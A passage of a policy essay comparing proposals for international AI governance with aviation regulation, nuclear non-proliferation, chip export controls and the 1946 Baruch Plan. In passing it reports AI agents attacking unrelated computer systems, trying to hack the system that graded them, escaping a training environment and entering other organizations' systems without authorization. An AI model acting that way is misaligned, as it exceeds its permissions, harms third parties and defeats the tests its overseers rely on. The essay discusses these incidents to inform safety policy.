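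The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, much as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft. Trager and colleagues argue that arms control is slow, that private companies do most frontier development, and that civilian rules could later serve as a model for military ones. The exclusion is a sensible way to start, but a government that found the standards inconvenient could move a training run into a military program, and a rival would have good reason to suspect it of doing so.

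### Proposals from AI companies and the White House

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the FAA as the template for American law. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results were bad enough. Internationally, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies with compatible standards. Members would share AI chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's conditions. This incentive resembles the one in the IAIO scheme, but the IAIO would certify any country with adequate regulation. Amodei's coalition would also require members to reject AI-powered repression, so China seems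 very unlikely to qualify.

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that testing before release was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

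- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
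- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the step on evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The legislation would also let the government block risky training, a much stronger power than blocking a release. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

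The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much a company will give up while its competitors remain free to continue. It also lends some weight to Karpf's doubts, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), about whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front, which does not make the rule wrong but is a good reason for someone else to write it.

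The White House has so far left the writing of safety standards to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control. Staff would monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

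The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. That makes the accord the nearest thing to an American standard for what developers should do during a large run, and, usefully, it starts before release. But it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead. A developer under the accord is like a conscientious aircraft manufacturer with no FAA overseeing it, so if an auditor finds that a model is unsafe and the board disagrees, the board's decision stands.

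OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in an essay of November 30, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards, so in effect the cap would rise whenever someone met the standard. OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, rather than by the size of the run. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. They say OpenAI lost ground to competitors in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. They did not propose a first limit,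 a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

All these proposals begin with companies or with one country's laws. The think tank IFP takes a more direct route to a common position, recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities, and start preparing ways to verify them. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's coalition because the dangers he describes would not stop at its borders. The institute would give a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. ICAO's history partly supports both sides. The regime began without the Soviet Union and worked, but passengers on Western airlines did not depend on the safety of Soviet ones. A dangerous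 AI model could harm people in every country, wherever it was trained.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that learning why a policy would not transfer is itself useful. The same applies to the comparison with aviation, which has three advantages that AI mostly lacks.

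One difference between aviation and AI is that everyone can see when aviation fails. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a flight recorder, and with 37 million flights a year, investigators can measure even very rare failures. AI companies have disclosed some incidents, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

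There are also too few frontier models for a clean record to prove much. None of the 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 had caused a catastrophe. Suppose that each had the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The probability of getting through all 30 safely would be:

(1 − *p*)^30

This is still 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so by the usual statistical standard the record cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per model. The true risk may be tiny, but the lack of disasters so far is not enough to show that it is.

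Defenders of standards can reply that aviation also learns from problems that don't end in crashes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers. Amodei would require companies to report serious AI incidents promptly, and evaluators working inside a company would not have to rely on its reports. This is a good answer for failures that are preceded by smaller problems, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious harm.

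Access to foreign markets is the second advantage. An airline that cannot land abroad loses its international business, and inspectors can examine its aircraft on the tarmac. Software crosses borders electronically, and Trager and colleagues accept that it is harder to control than physical goods. The threat of losing market access would probably work on a medium-sized country that wanted to sell AI services and buy chips. It would work less well between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and American export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips there, so each country has less AI trade to lose.

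The import rule is meant to solve this by covering any product whose supply chain includes uncertified AI. If governments could enforce it, the rule would threaten a large part of ordinary trade between the two countries. But inspectors cannot tell from a car which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and tracing their origin, which might work for software that companies sell openly. These techniques are unlikely to catch a manufacturer that used an uncertified model for advice and then deleted the conversation.

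The largest gap between aviation and AI is in engineering. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can justify such a number because they know how often components fail, and they test wings to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. AI has no equivalent calculation. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it. Unlike aircraft, AI agents can also try to interfere with their tests. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents tried to hack into the system that graded their performance.

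The timing of tests also matters more for AI than for aircraft. A new airliner that crashes on a test flight seldom kills anyone except its crew, but AI models have reached outside systems during evaluation, before release. An agreement that put its main checkpoint just before release, as the FAA does, would therefore miss part of the danger. The proposals for embedded evaluators and for power over training improve on the aviation model in this respect.

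But aviation did not begin with mature engineering. Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with official approval. Two broke apart in the air in early 1954, and investigators found that repeated pressurization had cracked the metal of the cabin. In response, manufacturers and regulators changed how they designed and tested aircraft. Supporters of AI standards can argue that their tests will improve in the same way. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. AI standard-setters would need to move faster than ICAO, which takes about two years on average to turn a proposal into a standard. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training run would grow 25-fold in that time.

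The aviation industry could learn from the Comet crashes, which killed 56 people, because the harm was limited. Whether AI can improve in the same way depends on how bad its first serious failure is. Scher and colleagues think it could kill everyone, which would leave no chance to improve standards afterwards. Amodei treats the comparison with aircraft as temporary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need stronger measures than those he was proposing.

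## The case for limiting who can train at scale, as in nuclear non-proliferation

Amodei's comparison with nuclear material suggests non-proliferation, or keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond those who already have it. For AI, the few states that can host the largest training runs would stop others from gaining that ability and would share the benefits of their models in exchange. Those few states might give up very little. An American company could carry out the 10^27 FLOP run imagined earlier with few restrictions, while a company in most other countries could not buy the 260,000 chips for it.

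Limits on who can train at scale are easier for great powers to accept than a cap on training, because such limits preserve those powers' lead. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviews arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers agreed to give up biological weapons, for instance, but they had nuclear ones. Non-proliferation is the only multilateral approach for which the paper finds a strong precedent. It makes cheating less alarming, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Governments can also track goods that cross borders without inspecting a rival's laboratories.

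### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, are nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by disarming.

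Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, though without a deadline. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

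The disarmament promise has disappointed many non-nuclear states. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the two superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. About 12,000 remain worldwide, and none of the five recognized nuclear powers has disarmed.

The treaty was also weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programs refused to sign. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, which showed exporters that sharing civilian nuclear technology could spread the weapon. They drew up a list of items they would sell only under inspection, and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Robichaud concludes that early AI agreements need not be strong either, provided governments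 tighten them when warnings come. But the nuclear regime took about three decades and several shocks to mature, while the size of the largest AI training run has been growing more than tenfold every year and a half.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that non-nuclear members do not divert material to weapons. This system is known as safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each facility they calculate:

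material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured material should be zero, but measurement errors mean that it rarely is. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a gap matters. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month.

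Accounting alone cannot always achieve this. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Safeguards at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and permanent inspectors.

Iraq exposed a worse problem. It had signed the NPT and accepted inspections, but inspectors looked only at what it declared, and it ran a secret weapons program elsewhere. The extent of the program became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. Participating states also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have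 brought the protocol into force.

The IAEA can report a violator but cannot punish it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses Iran to show how much enforcement depends on the great powers. After the agency found Iran in violation, the UN Security Council approved sanctions, which led to a deal in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later, partly because it had doubts about verification, and its renewed sanctions badly weakened the deal. An "IAEA for AI" could likewise tell governments who was cheating, but it would depend on them to respond.

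### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defense secretary had named eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built the bomb. But today only nine states have it, the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

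The regime has had some successes. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs, and Libya gave up its own in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. South Africa dismantled its six weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. Some other programs ended by force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

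The non-proliferation regime also had serious failures. Israel built its bomb in secret, and Pakistan acquired centrifuge designs and parts through the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who later sold the technology to others. Inspectors missed Iraq's program and secret plutonium extraction in Romania. North Korea is the only country to join the NPT and then get the bomb, after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the treaty when they built theirs.

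Researchers disagree about why the total stayed so low. Early forecasters assumed that any country that could build a bomb would do so. If they were right, controls on uranium and equipment would be the main explanation. Robichaud thinks most governments chose not to build one. Allies of the superpowers already had protection, the threat of sanctions or attack made a weapons program riskier, and a growing taboo made nuclear weapons less attractive. The political scientist Etel Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics, since leaders whose support depended on trade and foreign investment had more to lose from a weapons program.

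If supply controls kept most countries from building nuclear weapons, controls on chips might similarly limit who can train AI at scale. The precedent is weaker if most countries never much wanted the bomb, because nearly every government wants AI. A security guarantee can replace a nuclear arsenal, but not the benefits that governments want from AI in health care and economic growth.

### "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+"

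Two proposals try to address this demand by sharing what AI produces. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier developers against catastrophic risks, share the benefits of safe AI, and deny dangerous capabilities to states that did not join. The proposal starts with these countries because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A central organization would write standards for members to put into law, and its experts and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be cut off from advanced chips and models.

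The benefits might include cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity for running them, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips or model weights and then leave the agreement, which is the same problem that India's reactor posed. Cash and online access are safer for the giver, since it can stop providing either.

China poses a harder problem. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but concedes that an agreement without China would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry. The allies would then no longer control the chip supply, and would have to admit a country they had spent years trying to keep behind.

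In the "NPT+" model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, both powers belong to the club from the start. The model would combine limits on who can develop advanced AI, norms for how members use it, and compensation for everyone else. Outsiders could use the models online without holding the weights. Members would need to make only modest disclosures, perhaps including their doctrines for military use of AI.

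The paper also describes how such clubs weaken. Companies want to sell to excluded countries, and governments make exceptions for friendly ones. Western states ran a strict export-control system called CoCom against the Soviet bloc, but after the Cold War they replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. A regime may also become harder to maintain as it succeeds, because members stop fearing what it prevents.

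Whether NPT+ would make anyone safe depends on what its members do next. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads added little, and the two countries could agree to stop adding them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation might suffice for AI if developers learn to control their systems and then see little reason to build riskier ones. If each more powerful model continues to offer a large advantage, the members will keep taking risks, although fewer developers will be involved. The growth of the largest training runs suggests that the present situation is closer to this second case. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence would also object that even two members are too many.

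To join, the United States and China would also need a shared reason to stop others from training at scale. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that they both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that an AI equivalent is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

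### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain the club's own members without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals, who would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI and harm everyone. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and because each government expects this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

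A government might escalate from spying on an AI project to secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attacking the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bombing the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build large data centers away from cities. They argue that this situation already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

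Non-proliferation has a narrower purpose in their strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, somewhat as they do with enriched uranium, and would protect model weights from theft. The United States and China could both want this while otherwise competing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

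Deterrence by sabotage is the weakest part of the plan. A government that relies on MAIM must strike first, while still unsure what its rival's chips are computing and how close the project is to success, whereas one that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it is attacked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves, which the same strategy recommends, could therefore remove the mildest forms of sabotage as options. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that states would consider sabotage, but the threat of it might not keep the peace.

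### American chip controls

Governments have not agreed on any of these schemes, but the United States already restricts the supply of chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 rules also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. After the Trump administration dropped a later rule, it was unclear whether the 2023 rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did.

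The later rule, the AI Diffusion Framework (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), came closest to the NPT's classes of state because it sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. American partners and the industry protested, and the administration dropped it in May 2025. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. It warned that very strict controls would shut American companies out of large markets.

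Policy then loosened before it tightened again. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. BIS now considers applications case by case and limits sales to China to half the volume that American customers buy.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals with computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that were already providing such power have 90 days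 to get a license. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because BIS thinks diversion is more likely there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, at one data center or across linked ones. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than eight years to reach 10^26, so the rule applies far below the frontier. Because the threshold is based on a data center's computing power, the rule can restrict inference as well as training, although it exempts commercial recommender systems.

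The case of Megaspeed shows why the administration acted. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore has confirmed that it investigated the company over possible false declarations, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips brought into the country were sent elsewhere. The Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company, and Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to protect relations with China. Emery-Xu and colleagues had described this kind of pressure on non-proliferation two years earlier.

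These controls are a poor model of the nuclear bargain. Chinese companies accepted no obligation in return for a benefit, and no international body checks the rules. The main target is also the second-largest AI power, which NPT+ would need as a partner in the club. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists American technology leadership as part of the agency's mission. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded by threatening countermeasures. The controls do show that one supplier can restrict a great deal for a while. None of the seven largest known training runs was for a Chinese model, although American companies' larger budgets may partly explain this.

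### Where chips differ from uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison as a whole, but the case for limiting who can train depends on more specific points.

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas chips that can train a frontier model can also help doctors read scans or run a bank's customer service. A country that bought 26,000 H100s for such work could switch them all to training and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if the chips were well connected and its engineers knew how. The NPT has a similar weakness, because a state can enrich uranium for power stations and stop just short of a bomb. With AI, however, most large economies will want enough chips for civilian work that they could switch to a large training run.

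Supporters can answer that other countries need access to AI more than they need their own chips. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. This might satisfy a government that wants better hospitals, but it will not reassure one that fears being cut off. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that restrictions become difficult or impossible if national economies depend on the same chips as advanced AI.

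Models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. An owner may notice that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can also publish the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Controls on training don't restrict copies of an existing model, so a club would need its members to guard their weights and agree on which ones never to release. The November rule instead formally removed the control on weights that the 2025 framework had introduced. A copied model does not come with the chips to train the next one, so limits on training could still preserve a lead even if finished models leaked. But that lead would protect people only if the leaked models were not too dangerous themselves.

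Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while companies do most frontier AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because courts and regulators can punish a company far more easily than a state. Even a country without leading developers can fine a multinational billions of dollars. O'Keefe likewise thinks Chips for Peace would work best with private developers, but worries that governments would go easy on national champions or take over the work for military purposes. A successful company also has products to sell and can lobby its government for weaker controls.

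### The complaint of the have-nots

The NPT's critics have long objected that it lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. India refused to sign for this reason. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty that let only some countries train at scale would invite a stronger form of this objection, because a country can become rich without nuclear weapons but might fall steadily behind without advanced AI.

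Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that NPT+ would probably divide countries permanently into two tiers. They reply that AI's economies of scale are already doing this, even without a treaty. Few countries can afford a frontier training run today, so a legal ban would take little from the rest, and guaranteed access to the results could leave them better off than an open race would. O'Keefe proposes that the countries receiving the benefits take the lead in deciding what those benefits should be.

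This is a reasonable answer for a country with no prospect of training frontier models. It is much less attractive to a middle power such as India or France, which might otherwise develop its own. Online access is also worth less than what the NPT offered, because the treaty recognized a right to the technology itself, whereas a foreign company or government can cut off a subscription overnight.

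Countries that import nuclear fuel had a similar fear of being cut off, and since 2019 the IAEA has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy reactor fuel on the market. An AI club could similarly put chips and model weights under international management, so that a political dispute would not cut off a country's hospitals. It could also agree to limit the leaders' own training runs, much as the nuclear powers promised in 1968 to pursue disarmament, but this time with a date by which the limits would apply. That would make the bargain fairer, but the leaders would lose much of what made non-proliferation attractive to them.

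## The case for joint international control of the largest runs

A non-proliferation agreement would let the leading states keep their own training runs. Advocates of joint international control instead want one international body to carry out every run above an agreed size. This amounts to a cap on training runs by all companies and governments, including the leading states, with an exemption only for that body. The proposal appeals to people who see competition as the main danger but still want the benefits of more capable AI.

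The idea of joint international control dates from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to a United Nations agency. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

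### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected inspection alone

In January 1946, the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, led the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that built the bomb. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants unanimously concluded that the most obvious scheme would fail. Under that scheme, countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they didn't.

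Their main reason was that peaceful and military nuclear work have many steps in common. A reactor that supplies power also makes plutonium. If each country ran its own reactors, little more than a promise would keep a power program from becoming a bomb program. Rivals would doubt that promise, which would give them a motive to start secret work of their own.

Inspection also had practical problems. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Host countries would resent them, and few gifted scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and would be unable to look for devices based on principles they had never heard of.

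The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and operate safer reactors under license. International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. An official who found a uranium mine under inspection alone would have to work out what the ore was for, but under the plan any mine the authority did not run would be illegal, a "red light" whatever its owner's intentions. The authority would also attract good scientists, who could spot new ways to evade the rules.

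A country might still seize the authority's plants on its territory. To make this less tempting, the authority would spread the plants among countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The plan also relied on the mistaken technical assumption that the authority could supply reactor fuel "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is impossible.

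### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. In his speech of June 14, 1946, known as *The Baruch Plan*, he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such punishment. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic agreement.

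Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had also left American disarmament to the end, without a date. But Baruch wanted a survey of uranium resources first, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

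Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and two UN committees would exchange scientific information and oversee compliance. The Security Council would supervise both committees, and its permanent members would keep their veto. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

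Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which mattered less than Baruch thought. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* predicted that Gromyko would oppose it there. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

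### Would a fairer plan have worked?

According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet reaction supports them. *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition, and a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice.

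Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a more even-handed plan would have succeeded. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb by then, and he opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Many American officials had little enthusiasm for international control either, because they wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948.

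Even with goodwill, the two countries would have found it hard to agree on terms. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States where to bomb the Soviet program. Any staged transition would leave one side exposed for part of the time, and governments that disagree about their relative strength will also disagree about what counts as an equal exchange.

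Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the plan failed for several separate reasons, any of which might have been enough on its own. This is the more convincing account, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. It also makes the lesson for AI harsher than the one Boudreaux and colleagues draw, because although unequal terms can ruin an agreement, making them equal may not be enough to save it. One obstacle is smaller today. The United States and China both train advanced models, so neither would have to renounce something that only the other had ever possessed.

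### A single consortium for advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. The consortium would be the only organization in the world allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. Member states would keep a register of AI chips, deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, and require cloud companies to block runs above that limit.

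The consortium would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. It would start with models of about GPT-4's size, more than ten times the threshold, and try to match their abilities with designs that people could understand and keep within limits. It would build more capable models only after proving these safe. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The 10^27 FLOP run imagined earlier might therefore be many years away.

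Member states would support the consortium under a treaty and share its benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Any country could join the ban on outside runs, but only vetted scientists could work on the most advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. These are large gaps, since the 1946 dispute was mostly about who would control the authority and when.

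### CERN and Intelsat as models

Two existing types of organization are precedents for arranging ownership and votes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954 and owns its accelerators. Member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN does no military work and must make its results public. Scientists in Europe have lobbied for a "CERN for AI", and in a 2023 paper Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed using the model for a joint project on AI safety research.

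The CERN model suits safety research better than it suits the largest training runs. If governments thought a model too dangerous for companies to build, they could hardly publish its weights. The United States and China would also find it difficult to accept CERN's rule of one vote per country, because small states could outvote them on what may be the most valuable technology in the world.

Intelsat, which eleven countries set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, worked more like a company. Countries could buy satellite service from it without learning how to build a satellite. Its members owned the satellites jointly, and their votes depended on their investment. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61% of the shares, but important decisions also needed support from other members. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973,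 shares followed each member's use of the system, and no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes.

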